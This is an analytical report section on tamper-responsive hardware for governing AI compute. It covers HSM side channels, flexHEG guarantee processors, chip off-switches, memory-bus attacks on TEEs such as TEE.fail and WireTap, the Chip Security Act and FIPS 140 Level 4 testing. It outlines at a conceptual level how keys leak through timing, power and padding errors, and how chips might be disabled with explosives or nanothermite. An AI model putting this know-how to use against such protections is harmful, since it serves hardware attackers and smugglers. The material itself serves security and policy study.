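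Nobody has published the details of the weakness. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, reviews the evidence that it concerns 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which HSMs, phones and security keys commonly use for signatures. One outside analyst speculates that breaking such a key might take between 2^64 and 2^85 operations instead of 2^128. The US government says there is no immediate, widespread threat.

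If attackers can calculate a signing method's private keys from its public keys, they can easily impersonate every device that uses the method, however good its enclosure. The maker would have to switch the device to a different method, which some hardware does not allow. Petersson notes that nobody can update the firmware of an existing YubiKey, a popular security key.

### Leaks through timing and power

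A device can also reveal a key through how long it takes to answer or how much power it draws. For example, a simple RSA signing program goes through the private key one bit at a time, squaring a number for every bit and also performing a multiplication if the bit is a 1. If each of these steps takes one microsecond, signing with the 8-bit key 10000001 takes 10 microseconds, and signing with 11111111 takes 16.

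The total time reveals only how many ones the key contains. But in many designs, each multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker who knows the messages can guess one bit of the key, predict which messages should take longer if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with thousands of measurements. They then move on to the next bit. A recording of the chip's power use can show the bits in order more directly, because squaring and multiplying may produce visibly different patterns.

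The 4758 Model 2 has an arithmetic circuit that takes the same time whatever the data. IBM says this removes the need for blinding, in which software mixes a random number into each message before the calculation so that an attacker can't predict the timing. However, a fixed running time doesn't guarantee constant power consumption. An HSM draws its power from the computer it sits in, and the owner of that computer can measure the current without touching the mesh. Designers can filter the supply or hide the key's effect with random numbers, but they need to measure how much information still leaks.

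Error messages can leak information too. A paper archived by Packet Storm describes attacks on the commands that import encrypted keys into several kinds of device. The device decrypts what it receives and reports an error if the padding is wrong. An attacker can work out the imported key by sending many altered versions of the ciphertext and noting which ones cause an error. Press reports at the time said this took 13 minutes on one type of security token.

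Such leaks can stay hidden in certified products. In 2024, researchers disclosed one, known as EUCLEAK, in Infineon security chips used in YubiKeys, and owners who wanted a hardware fix had to replace the device. 808bits' blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists EUCLEAK among several flaws that reached customers in FIPS-validated modules.

### Which of these flaws a proof could exclude

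In most of these cases, attackers extracted the secret through a connection that the device needs in order to work. A designer can remove unnecessary commands, but an HSM must answer some requests to be useful. Better sensors would not have helped, because the requests looked like ordinary use.

Formal verification could have excluded several of the flaws, provided that someone had stated the right property.

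| Flaw | Property to prove | What the proof would assume |
|---|---|---|
| CCA command sequences | No sequence of commands reveals a protected key | The model includes an attacker who can search for short keys |
| IBM's coding error | The code enforces every rule in the specification | The processor runs the code correctly |
| Ledger's memory errors | No message makes the program misuse its memory | The processor runs the code correctly |
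| Ledger's update flaw | The device installs only software signed by the maker | Nobody can forge the maker's signature |
| Timing leaks | Running time does not depend on the key | The designer knows how long each instruction takes |
| Power leaks | Power consumption reveals too little to find the key | Measurements of the chip describe its consumption accurately |
| Weak mathematics | Nobody can feasibly calculate the private key | Some mathematical problem is hard to solve |

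The memory errors are the clearest case for formal proof, because memory safety is the same property for every program and engineers can prove it without foreseeing how an attacker would exploit a violation. Attacks that use sequences of commands are harder to rule out. IBM had rules about which keys could encrypt which others, and a proof that the CCA followed those rules would have caught the coding error, but an attacker could still have extracted the card's keys. To prevent this, the designers would have had to prove a security property for every possible sequence of commands and account for an attacker using a $995 board to search for a DES key in parallel.

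Power leaks depend on the physical chip as well as its program, so a proof that a chip doesn't leak its keys this way relies on accurate measurements of the chip. Nobody has an unconditional proof that the mathematics of a signature scheme is secure. Cryptographers can show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some other problem, but they believe that problem is hard because many people have failed to solve it. If someone finds a fast solution, the device is no longer secure, even though the proof is still valid.

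Attackers can also combine flaws of different kinds. Clayton and Bond expected future attacks to exploit a mistake in the specification together with a mistake in the code, and doubted that analysing the specification or the code separately would reveal such attacks. Verification would have to prove both that the specification protects the keys under every sequence of commands and that the code on the device does exactly what the specification requires.

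## Applying tamper response to AI chips

Premise 4 is that nobody can use a chip for what the rules forbid once its keys are erased. This does not follow from the first three premises, because the chip's arithmetic circuits still work without the keys. The designers therefore have to build the chip so that the premise holds.

### What the response has to achieve

How a chip must react to tampering depends on what its designers want to protect. If they want to protect secrets, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces), the chip must erase its keys and any unencrypted data, much as the 4758 does, because a single break-in would expose the weights. Petrie and Aarne also want intrusions to be known, so that nobody returns an opened chip to service. They suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that staff investigate any accelerator that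 stops sending it.

A regulator may instead want attestations that nobody can forge, such as a signed record of how much computation went into a model. Erasing a chip's signing key when someone opens it protects those records, but a company could still run the opened chip without signing anything. Suppose a company has declared 10,000 chips, and its records account for the full capacity of only 9,900. The other 100 may be broken, or they may be training a forbidden model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this bookkeeping as compute accounting. It gives the regulator a reason to inspect the other 100 chips, but does not stop them from running.

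Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break rules only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty. Signs of tampering can deter a covert adversary if someone inspects the chips, but not an overt one. To prevent forbidden use by an overt adversary, the chip has to disable itself before the adversary can remove the restriction.

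| Aim | Response needed | What the opened chip can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights and data | Erase keys and data, and make the intrusion known | Compute, but not read the secrets |
| Make attestations unforgeable | Erase the signing key, or leave traces for inspectors | Compute, but not prove what it computed |
| Prevent forbidden use | Disable the chip permanently | Nothing, if the response works |

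Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent forbidden use, so their proposal depends more on the destructive parts they mention briefly than on deleting keys.

### The flexHEG design

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for chips of this kind. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* called it essential that nobody could bypass the compliance check, even by sophisticated tampering, without making the device permanently inoperable. In 2025, Petrie, Aarne, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann worked out the idea in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

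A flexHEG device has a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. A secure enclosure holds both chips and the AI chip's memory. If sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion, a separate circuit erases the secrets on both chips, including the key used to sign attestations. The same circuit can optionally disable the AI chip.

Suppose a company trains a model on such devices. Each guarantee processor checks that the job obeys the current rules and, if the rules require an operating licence, that the device's licence has not expired. It then lets the instructions through, counts the operations, and encrypts any data sent to other chips. At the end, the processors combine their counts into a signed statement, for example that the run used less than a certain amount of computation. The statement reveals nothing else about the model or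 the data.

The processor accepts new rules only if enough parties from a preset list have signed them, and the list could include several governments. An owner might not install a rule they disliked, so the processor can also block the AI chip after too long without an update, perhaps three months. The designers want the processor to be open source so that rival states can check it for backdoors.

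Petrie and Aarne's preferred arrangement, which they call an interlock, puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The processor then does not have to trust the chip's own account of what it is doing. But it has to encrypt a great deal of data. An Nvidia H100 exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and encrypting a byte takes about 75 operations:

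900 × 10^9 × 75 ≈ 6.8 × 10^13 operations per second

This is about 3% of what the H100 can perform, so Petrie and Aarne would use dedicated encryption circuits.

Encryption also makes a wiped chip less useful, because the chip cannot read what intact chips send and so cannot join their cluster. An owner who has opened many chips could still bypass their guarantee processors and connect them to one another. However, training a large model takes thousands of chips (Meta used 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model). The owner would have to break into thousands of chips, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights needs to succeed only once.

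### Ways of disabling a chip

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy the AI chip's ability to compute.

| Method | Effect | What it demands of the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors | A stored charge sends excessive voltage through critical parts | Little, because others can add the circuit to existing boards |
| Antifuses | Many tiny connections close permanently and leave the chip in a state in which it cannot work | A new chip design, so it cannot protect existing chips |
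| Nanothermite | A reactive material on the chip's surface burns and destroys the circuits | Access to the chip's surface, and an experimental material |

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts disconnected, and a high voltage connects it permanently. A designer could spread thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip and make the circuits work only while certain ones stay disconnected. An attacker would find the damage from connecting them much harder to repair than a single cut wire, but the chip's maker has to plan for the antifuses from the start.

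Each method needs energy at the moment of the attack, so an intruder will try to cut off that energy first. Capacitors that charge during normal operation may be empty after the chip has sat on a shelf for a month. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that an attacker might disable the high-voltage source that programs antifuses.

The 2024 memo suggests using a powered circuit to hold back the ignition of reactive material, so that losing power would set the material off. An attacker could then no longer defeat the mechanism by waiting for the battery to run down, but an honest owner with a flat battery would lose the chip.

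Early versions might use a gentler method. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a server could wipe the boot ROM, which holds the code a chip needs to start. This needs no new hardware, but it fails if the attacker can get a copy of the code and write it back. Encrypted firmware has the same weakness, and Petrie and Aarne warn that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak the firmware.

In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad proposed a design in which slicing the device open would destroy both the processor and the keys for decrypting its memory. Many fuses would lie between layers of PUFs that supply those keys.

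*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, presented by a hardware developer at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, describes eight attempts to destroy Nvidia P100 processors with small explosive charges under the supervision of licensed staff. Four attempts destroyed the chip and one knocked it loose. In the other three, the chip survived or the charge had no clear effect.

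The talk presents the method as reliable when the charge is in the right position. However, only one of the eight tests used the final arrangement, and none connected the charge to a tamper sensor. Data centres would also need permits and trained staff, and the developer had not yet built a container to make the device safe to ship and handle.

### Keeping chips off by default

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a chip that cannot work unless it has recently received permission. The chip does not need sensors or a self-destruct mechanism, and it does not have to respond to tampering before the intruder succeeds.

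The chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. When the chip powers up, each block has a usage allowance of zero and keeps its operation disabled. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to an authority. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key the manufacturer built into its wiring, then raises its allowance. Each use of the operation reduces the allowance, and the block disables the operation again when the allowance reaches zero.

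The main design stores no secret on the chip, so an attacker cannot extract one by probing the chip or measuring its power consumption. Cutting the power also leaves the chip switched off. An attacker would instead have to alter the circuits, which are smaller than the resolution of most common focused ion beams.

A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. If an attacker had to modify all 10,000 and each modification had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, the chance of success would be

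0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. Repetition protects the chip here because a mistake anywhere can ruin it. The attacker might get by with part of the chip, which would improve these odds.

The calculation does not apply to a flaw that every block shares. A logical error in the design, a computation that avoids all the controlled circuits, or theft of the authority's private key could unlock the whole chip at once. Petrie suggests mixing several block designs and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

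The off-switch meets premise 4 better than key erasure does, because the chip needs continuing permission to compute. But nobody has shown that it works. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates both off-switches and flexHEG as needing research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes.

### Heat, cables and repairs

An AI chip produces too much heat to be wrapped in a mesh and sealed in resin, as IBM did with the 4758. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

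To cool the chip while warming by 15°C, air would have to flow at about 66 litres a second, and water at a little over a litre a minute. An air-cooled enclosure therefore needs large vents, but the mesh in its wall is meant to detect a hole less than a millimetre wide. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the vents with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and monitoring the foam's shape with radio waves.

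Liquid cooling needs smaller openings. The pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. Designers could also place the mesh between the chip and its cooling plate. This would leave the plumbing outside, but the mesh would have to be very thin and conduct heat well.

Data cables are another weak point. Only a thin ribbon cable left the 4758, whereas an AI chip has fast connections to neighbouring chips, a host computer and a wider network. If the enclosure covers a single chip, everything that leaves the chip has to be encrypted. A larger enclosure keeps more of this traffic inside.

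The need for repairs is a reason to keep enclosures small. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure after sealing it, because an attacker could disguise tampering as maintenance, but hardware in large clusters often fails. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. Applying that share to all 466 gives about 0.15 hardware interruptions per accelerator per year.

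Most such faults may not require a new part. If one in ten does (an invented figure), an enclosure with one accelerator would need a replacement part about once every 65 years, a tray of four about once every 16 years, and a rack of 72 about once a year.

Manufacturers could therefore seal a rack only if it contained spare chips. Over five years, the rack would average about 5.5 failures. If failures are independent and unused spares do not fail, ten spares would be enough for about 97% of racks. Spares work best when every chip connects through central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Google's chips connect in a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

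The size of the enclosure also affects how soon it could be ready and what an intruder gains. A chip-sized enclosure can protect the chip from early in the supply chain, and attacking it probably takes a focused ion beam or similar tools. But it has to fit the particular chip, so the chip's maker would have to cooperate for years. A rack-sized enclosure can use standard dimensions and is likely to be faster to design. But it has a larger surface to defend, and one breach gives the attacker 72 accelerators.

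### False alarms across 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators in enclosures that permanently disable their contents when an alarm sounds, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in 1,000 years.

| Enclosure | Number needed | False alarms a year | Accelerators lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 100,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Tray of 4 | 25,000 | 25 | 100 |
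| Rack of 72 | 1,389 | 1.4 | 100 |

The company loses 100 accelerators a year in every case, or 0.1% of the total. With larger enclosures, it loses them in bigger groups, and would probably lose more overall because each enclosure has more sensors and a larger mesh. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily tolerate an added cost of 1–2%, so this loss seems affordable. A training run on 16,000 accelerators would stop about 16 more times a year, compared with more than 3,000 interruptions a year at the rate Meta experienced.

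Such a low rate requires an insensitive alarm. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second takes about 3.2 × 10^10 a year. To keep false alarms to one in 1,000 years, noise can cross the alarm threshold only about once in 3 × 10^13 readings. If the noise follows a normal distribution and each reading is independent, the threshold must be about 7.5 standard deviations from the average. An intrusion that shifts the reading by five standard deviations would usually not trigger the alarm. The device could use a lower threshold and wait for several suspicious readings in a row, but this would give the intruder more time before erasure begins.

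False alarms with a shared cause could do far more damage than random ones. If the cooling failed in a hall with 10,000 accelerators and the heat set off the tamper response in every enclosure, the company would lose all 10,000 in an afternoon. Random false alarms would take a century to destroy that many.

A state that could trigger the tamper response remotely could destroy a rival's AI industry. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the detection and response circuits entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that no message over the network can trigger them. This protects against a stolen password or a malicious update, but the sensors still react to their surroundings. An attacker who took over a building's cooling system might be able to heat the enclosures until they responded. To prevent this, designers would have to set the temperature threshold above anything the building's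 equipment could cause, or stop the chip at high temperatures without destroying it.

Licences create another way to shut chips down remotely, because the authority can refuse to renew them. Dalrymple wants governments to be able to restrict chips only under published policies, with no secret way to do so. Compliant chips could also stop working if they lose contact with the authority or if the authority loses its signing keys. Petrie therefore recommends issuing licences that last for days and storing backup keys in several places.

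### What a state could defeat

Petrie and Aarne judge from the public literature that the best enclosures available today are very difficult to get into, but they think states can probably defeat them. They find it hard to estimate what this would cost per device, which matters because a state would need thousands of unrestricted chips to train a large model.

Suppose a chip costs *P*, an attempt to open it costs *A*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If a failed attempt destroys the chip, each unrestricted chip costs on average

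(*P* + *A*) / *s*

With invented figures of $40,000 for the chip, $10,000 for the attempt and a success rate of one in four, the expected cost is $200,000 if a failed attempt disables the chip. If a failed attempt only erases the keys, the attacker can still use the chip, and the cost is just *P* + *A*, or $50,000. Disabling the chip therefore makes mistakes expensive. But a state would make most of its mistakes while learning, and if its method eventually worked nine times in ten, the expected cost would fall to about $56,000.

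Dalrymple originally imagined a tamper-proof device that would enforce its rules without outside help, so that no authority would need to know where it was. Petrie and colleagues consider this infeasible, at least for the first versions. They expect to need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations. Dalrymple is also less sure that engineers can secure hardware against physical attack than that they can write software without exploitable bugs.

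Petrie and Aarne prioritize a tamper-evident enclosure in their plan for further work, and they think it could be ready in one to three years. They suggest leaving stronger tamper response to a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research. Ansari likewise argues that chips should meet a standard like the one for nuclear inspections, under which inspectors can detect violations, rather than be tamper-proof. Both approaches would help against covert adversaries, but neither would stop a state that openly removed the restrictions from its chips.

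### Today's chips and the memory-bus attacks

Current AI accelerators offer confidential computing, which protects data in a trusted execution environment (TEE) while a program is using it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that TEEs aim to keep data private and computations correct on servers that the user does not control. Cloud customers can use a TEE to hide a model from the company that owns the server.

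*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt the links between the GPU and the main processor (CPU), and among GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after a chain of attestations passes verification. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, extends the encryption across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Support varies between manufacturers, and Jang says in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips do not yet have it.

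These features protect more against hostile software than against physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's threat model builds on those of Intel's and AMD's TEEs and includes an attacker who controls the server's operating system. But Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between the CPU and its memory. The CPU encrypts what it stores in memory, but the wires to the memory run outside the chip, where the server's owner can reach them. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the attacks to its successor, DDR5, with equipment that cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

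TEE.fail exploits the fact that when a CPU writes the same data to the same place twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires. An observer cannot read the data directly, but can see when a value recurs, and can gradually work out a secret key by watching a program that uses it. Battering RAM interferes with the memory instead, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that a cheap DDR4 device of this kind evaded the CPU's start-up check for manipulated memory.

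The TEE.fail attack extracted keys that Intel and AMD processors use for attestation, in some cases from fully updated machines. These keys also made it possible to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI workloads on a GPU with no protection. This did not require the GPU's own key, because the verifier also relied on the CPU.

WireTap similarly affected two blockchain services, Secret Network and Crust. Wombatech (2025) reports that both relied on attestations to show that the people running the networks' computers could not interfere with other users' data. After the attack, any untrusted user could present a convincing attestation. An attestation also does not show whether the server is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's basement.

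According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside their threat models. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that AMD has since introduced mitigations for some aspects of attacks on memory. It also presents a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

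The processors had no tamper-responsive enclosure to detect the device on the memory wires. An attacker would have to get through the mesh to attach such a device inside a flexHEG enclosure. But the enclosure would have to contain every component whose key the verifier trusts, including the CPU and its memory. The British PIN terminals failed because their designers left one important wire outside, and an AI server has many more important wires to enclose.

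### Prototypes and the Chip Security Act

The hope in the 2024 memo was for compelling prototypes of complete devices by the end of 2025. Developers have built some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside, which helps identify the kind of work it is doing. A team listed in Protocol Labs' directory is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that would disable itself if its owner broke the rules. The team has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and has raised philanthropic funding. The explosive tests at BSides Las Vegas covered only the destructive response. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the full flexHEG design as an idea without a working prototype.

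Even a finished design would take years to come into wide use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace existing ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Hardware that parties other than the manufacturer could add to existing servers might be ready sooner.

Meanwhile, US lawmakers are pursuing the narrower aim of detecting chip smuggling to China through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. However, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him the company could track its chips.

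The Act is not yet law. By July 2026 there was a move to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his was the last approval needed to attach them and that the text could appear within days.

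The Chip Security Act does not appear to require any tamper response. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which defines "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, hardware and physical measures. The options include periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location, and Newsroom America also lists company attestations. The Commerce Department needs to choose only one option, so it could satisfy the Act without requiring chips to detect an intruder, erase a key or disable themselves.

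Location signals would still depend on a key. A chip proves its identity by signing a message with the key, and the delay before its reply arrives roughly limits how far away it can be. A smuggler who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer at the approved address, which would reply in the chip's place after the chip had gone abroad. Petrie and colleagues recommend that export rules also require tamper response, in case a foreign government seizes the chips. If the March text becomes law, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips.

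## What FIPS 140 Level 4 certification tests

Premise 5 requires engineers to prove premises 1 to 4 rather than rely on tests alone. The strongest assurance now available for tamper-responsive hardware is a FIPS 140 Level 4 certificate, which shows that an independent laboratory attacked the enclosure and failed to get in undetected. To earn the first Level 4 certificate, for its 4758 card, IBM also had to supply a mathematical proof about the card's software.

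NIST set up the certification programme in July 1995 and runs it with a Canadian government agency. A laboratory tests the module, and the two governments review the results. Any manufacturer can claim that its product complies with the standard, but only a module that has been through this process counts as validated. NIST's web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), updated in November 2026, reports more than 5,000 validated modules.

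The laboratory rates a module separately in areas such as physical security, key management and self-tests. The overall level is the lowest of these ratings, so a module with Level 4 physical security and Level 3 key management gets a Level 3 certificate.

### The four levels

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (1994), better known as FIPS 140-1, introduced the levels. NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-1 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2002) later gave laboratories instructions on how hard to attack modules at each level.

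| Level | Physical protection | What the tester tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade equipment | No attack on the enclosure |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or pick-resistant locks | Opening and reclosing the case without a trace, with tools from a hardware store or hobby shop |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens it, or hard resin | Prying the cover off or unscrewing it, and probing through any gap |
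| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction | Drilling, milling, grinding, dissolving and anything else that available technology allows |

At Level 3, a tester may drill out a visible rivet but may not drill through the enclosure. A manufacturer can therefore pass with a switch under the lid, as in the early bank HSMs. Smith and colleagues thought that setting the components in resin might be enough to pass. The word "hard" also needed a definition, and slides from ICMC, a conference on cryptographic modules, describe testing hard coatings over a range of temperatures, but without milling, drilling or grinding.

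### What Level 4 requires

In 1994 NIST described the aim of Level 4 as "to detect a penetration of the device from any direction". If someone tries to cut through the enclosure, the module should detect the attempt and erase all its critical security parameters. These parameters are unprotected keys, passwords and similar data whose disclosure or alteration would compromise security.

At Level 4, FIPS 140-2, the 2001 edition of NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, calls for a "complete envelope of protection". The module must have "a very high probability" of detecting penetration and must respond with immediate zeroization. The standard gives no figure for that probability.

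A Level 4 module must also be protected against abnormal voltages and temperatures. The manufacturer can build in sensors that trigger erasure, as IBM did, or subject the module to environmental tests that provide "a reasonable assurance" of security. This requirement covers only voltage and temperature, so a module can reach Level 4 without the radiation sensor that IBM fitted to the 4758.

According to its security policy (IBM, 2023), the IBM 4770, the successor to the 4769, erases its secrets at the same temperature limits as the 4769, −38°C and 90°C. The hardness tests took place at −42°C and 93°C, just beyond those limits even after allowing for the sensors' tolerances. An attacker who tried to soften the enclosure with heat, or make it brittle with cold, would therefore trigger erasure before reaching a temperature the tests had not covered.

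Finally, FIPS 140-1 required Level 4 manufacturers to supply a security policy, a state-transition model of the software, source code annotated to match that model, and a formal mathematical model with a proof of security.

### How the 4758 passed

InfoGard Laboratories evaluated the IBM 4758. There was no fixed list of physical attacks to prepare for, so IBM's engineers had to anticipate as many as they could, knowing that the laboratory would try as many as possible. The mesh, the sensors and the erasing circuit all had to satisfy the laboratory.

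To meet some requirements, IBM had to add hardware that the card's design did not need. Levels 3 and 4 forbid loading unencrypted keys over the connection that carries other data, so IBM added a serial port for loading them. Where the card allowed a bypass, the standard required two independent hardware actions to activate it. IBM's security engineers had to explain this requirement to circuit designers, who would otherwise have removed the extra components.

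The documents came to nearly 1,000 pages. IBM had designed the card around a concise security policy, but the laboratory needed a much more detailed one covering every decision about access. Smith and colleagues say the formal analysis of the software alone was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses.

IBM then had to demonstrate that the card worked as documented. For each test on a long list, the engineers worked out what it meant for their device, wrote a plan and waited for the laboratory to approve it. They then built automated tools and ran the demonstration live, including every error condition.

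Part of the effort had little to do with security. IBM lost about a month on tests of its cryptographic algorithms. It failed one round because of typographical errors in the data format, and another because the standard was ambiguous on a minor point and the test program used a different interpretation from IBM's.

### Negotiating the largest undetected hole

The hardest question was how large a hole an intruder could make without setting off the alarm. Read literally, the Level 4 rule required the card to detect every hole, which no mesh can do.

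IBM, the laboratory and NIST therefore had to discuss how an attacker might make a hole. After long negotiation, they agreed on a specification of state-of-the-art penetration technology, and the laboratory tested the card against it. Smith and colleagues do not give the size of the hole.

NIST issued general guidance on December 7, 1998, a few weeks after the 4758 received its certificate. Under this guidance, an envelope fails if the laboratory gets through it "using readily available/obtainable technology" and gains undetected physical access to critical security parameters. The phrase refers to technology that exists during the module's validation. At the time, NIST classed an X-ray machine as available and an electron tunnelling microscope as unavailable.

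The same rule therefore leads to a different test as attack tools become more widely available. A tester in 2026 could reasonably rent a focused ion beam to use on an enclosure that a tester in 1998 would have attacked with drills and solvents. But a certificate from 1998 is evidence only of resistance to the methods available then, even if the card is still in use decades later.

The guidance also lets the laboratory assume a determined attacker who lacks the equipment and expertise of a government agency or a large university. IBM designed the 4758 to stop funded organisations, the top class in its ranking of attackers, but the certificate required resistance only to weaker attackers. The test therefore does not cover a state that wants to remove the restrictions from thousands of AI chips.

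The test is also limited because a module fails only if the laboratory reaches a key or similar data. The guidance expressly excludes attackers who want to learn how the device works rather than obtain its keys. On a restricted AI chip, an intruder might leave the keys alone and rewire the circuit that checks for compliance, so a laboratory would need to count access to that circuit as a failure too. In 1999, Smith and colleagues asked for a similar change, wanting the standard to protect any data a module needs to work correctly, including data that is not secret.

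They also thought it impractical to guarantee or test that a device detects every penetration. They asked NIST to state in the next edition of the standard the maximum size of a hole that may go undetected, along with conditions such as whether the drill conducts electricity. Publishing a figure would make tests at different laboratories comparable, but attackers would also learn how small a tool they need.

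The same paper proposed a "Level 3½" for devices of moderate value, with a full detection envelope that could miss holes 10 to 100 times as large as Level 4 allows. If the Level 4 limit were 0.1 millimetres (an invented figure), the Level 3½ limit would be 1 to 10 millimetres. NIST later included five levels in a 2007 draft of its standard but went back to four in the revised draft, according to its *FIPS-140-3, Revised DRAFT Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2009).

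### Whether Level 4 still requires a formal model

FIPS 140-2 kept the formal model at Level 4. FIPS 140-3, which took effect in September 2019, refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for its requirements. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, there are few major technical changes.

The formal model appears to be one of the requirements dropped from the new edition. atsec (2019), an accredited laboratory, lists documentation annotated with preconditions and postconditions among the new edition's strictest requirements. A precondition is what must be true when a part of the software starts, and a postcondition is what should be true when it finishes. For a routine that erases a key, the precondition might be that the address it receives is where the key is stored, and the postcondition that this address contains only zeros.

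Such statements are a useful first step towards a proof because they specify what the software should do, but a manufacturer can write and test them without proving anything. If Level 4 no longer requires a formal model, a manufacturer can now reach it with less mathematics than IBM needed in 1998, and the certificate is further from what premise 5 requires.

The new edition goes further in other respects. It has a separate area for non-invasive security, which concerns attacks such as power analysis that leave the enclosure intact. atsec's list also includes a way for the operator to authenticate a delivered module with information from the vendor. Smith and colleagues raised both matters in 1999. On the second, they asked how a customer who opens the box can know that nobody tampered with the card on its way from the factory.

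### What a certificate leaves out

FIPS 140-1 states that conformance "does not guarantee that a particular module is secure". NIST designed the requirements to protect unclassified data against "cost-effective attacks" by adversaries such as hackers, organised crime and business competitors. It aimed to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

The Level 4 rules do not specify how much an attack would cost. The PIN terminals in British shops had to meet a less demanding standard, but Visa's rules gave a figure of $25,000 per terminal. A regulator can't tell from a Level 4 certificate whether opening a module would cost $100,000 or $10 million, and the difference could decide whether a state would try it on thousands of chips.

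Nor does the certificate give a probability of failure. Suppose a laboratory makes 50 independent attempts to open a module, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of this result would be

0.95^50 ≈ 0.077

or about 1 in 13. The tests would therefore be weak evidence against a 5% success rate, and an attacker with that rate would need 20 modules on average to open one. At the $50,000 per attempt assumed earlier for an AI chip, this comes to $1 million per unrestricted chip. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory's methods are as good as the attacker's. An attacker who has found a better one may succeed almost every time.

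Certification also does not cover attacks invented after the evaluation. According to IBM's policy for the 4770, the module keeps its secrets despite "foreseeable physical or logical attacks". NIST issued the certificate in August 2023, two years before researchers discovered the Chypnosis attack, which freezes a chip by dropping its voltage. Nobody has shown that this attack works on a 4770, but the original evaluation could not have included it.

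Some known attacks are outside the evaluation too. Under FIPS 140-2, a manufacturer can claim protection against power analysis in an area called "mitigation of other attacks". The 4770 is rated "N/A" in this area. It still received an overall rating of Level 4, because the overall rating is the lowest of the area ratings, excluding areas that do not apply. A buyer therefore can't rely on the certificate for the part of premise 3 that concerns leaks through power consumption.

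The certificate for the 4770 covers more software than IBM submitted for the 4758. It includes the operating system and the application that processes customers' commands, both of which the policy for the 4758 Model 2 left out. But it applies only to particular hardware part numbers and firmware versions. If the owner loads any other firmware, the module is no longer validated.

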